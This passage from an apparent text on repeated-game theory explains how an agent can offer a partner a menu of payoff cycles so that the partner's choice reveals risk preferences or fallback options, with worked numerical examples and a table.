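An agent can also propose two or more targets and let its partner choose. S++ tries different targets over time, but offering them together avoids rounds of failed coordination. If the targets differ only in how much of the same thing the partner gets, it will always choose the larger amount, so its choice reveals nothing about its utilities.

Suppose player 1 in the two-project game is risk neutral and offers two plans for the next 20 rounds. One is the Nash cycle of three rounds of A and one of B, which pays player 2 $75. The other is a coin toss between playing A every round, which pays player 2 $100, and alternating between A and B, which pays $50. Both plans give player 1 an expected $150, so player 1 can let player 2 choose. A risk-averse player 2 will choose the cycle.

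Player 2 may hide this preference if the agent will use it later. If Player 2's utility is the square root of their total earnings, the coin toss is worth about $73 to them, so choosing it would cost them only about $2. But a Nash agent that learned their utility would cut their earnings to $50 in the next 20 rounds. To get honest choices, the agent has to commit to not using them against Player 2.

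Choices between targets can also reveal a fallback. Return to the case where player 2's side job is equally likely to pay 0 or 4. Player 1 can offer these two cycles:

| Cycle | Player 1's average | Player 2's average if the job pays 0 | Player 2's average if the job pays 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| A, A, A, stay out | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4.75 |

If player 2's job pays 4, they will choose to stay out in every fourth round. If it pays nothing, they are indifferent, so a tiny bonus is enough to get them to choose B. Player 1 then expects about 5.6 per round without player 2 ever having to report a fallback, compared with 5 from offering only "always A" and 3.75 from offering only the Nash cycle.

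The menu works because it wastes some rounds, as van Damme and Lang's result requires. Once player 2 has chosen to stay out in every fourth round, both players would do better by switching to always A, which gives them 5 each. If player 2 expects the agent to agree to that switch, even a player with no side job will choose to stay out. The menu therefore works only if the agent is willing to keep the arrangement when both players know they could improve it.
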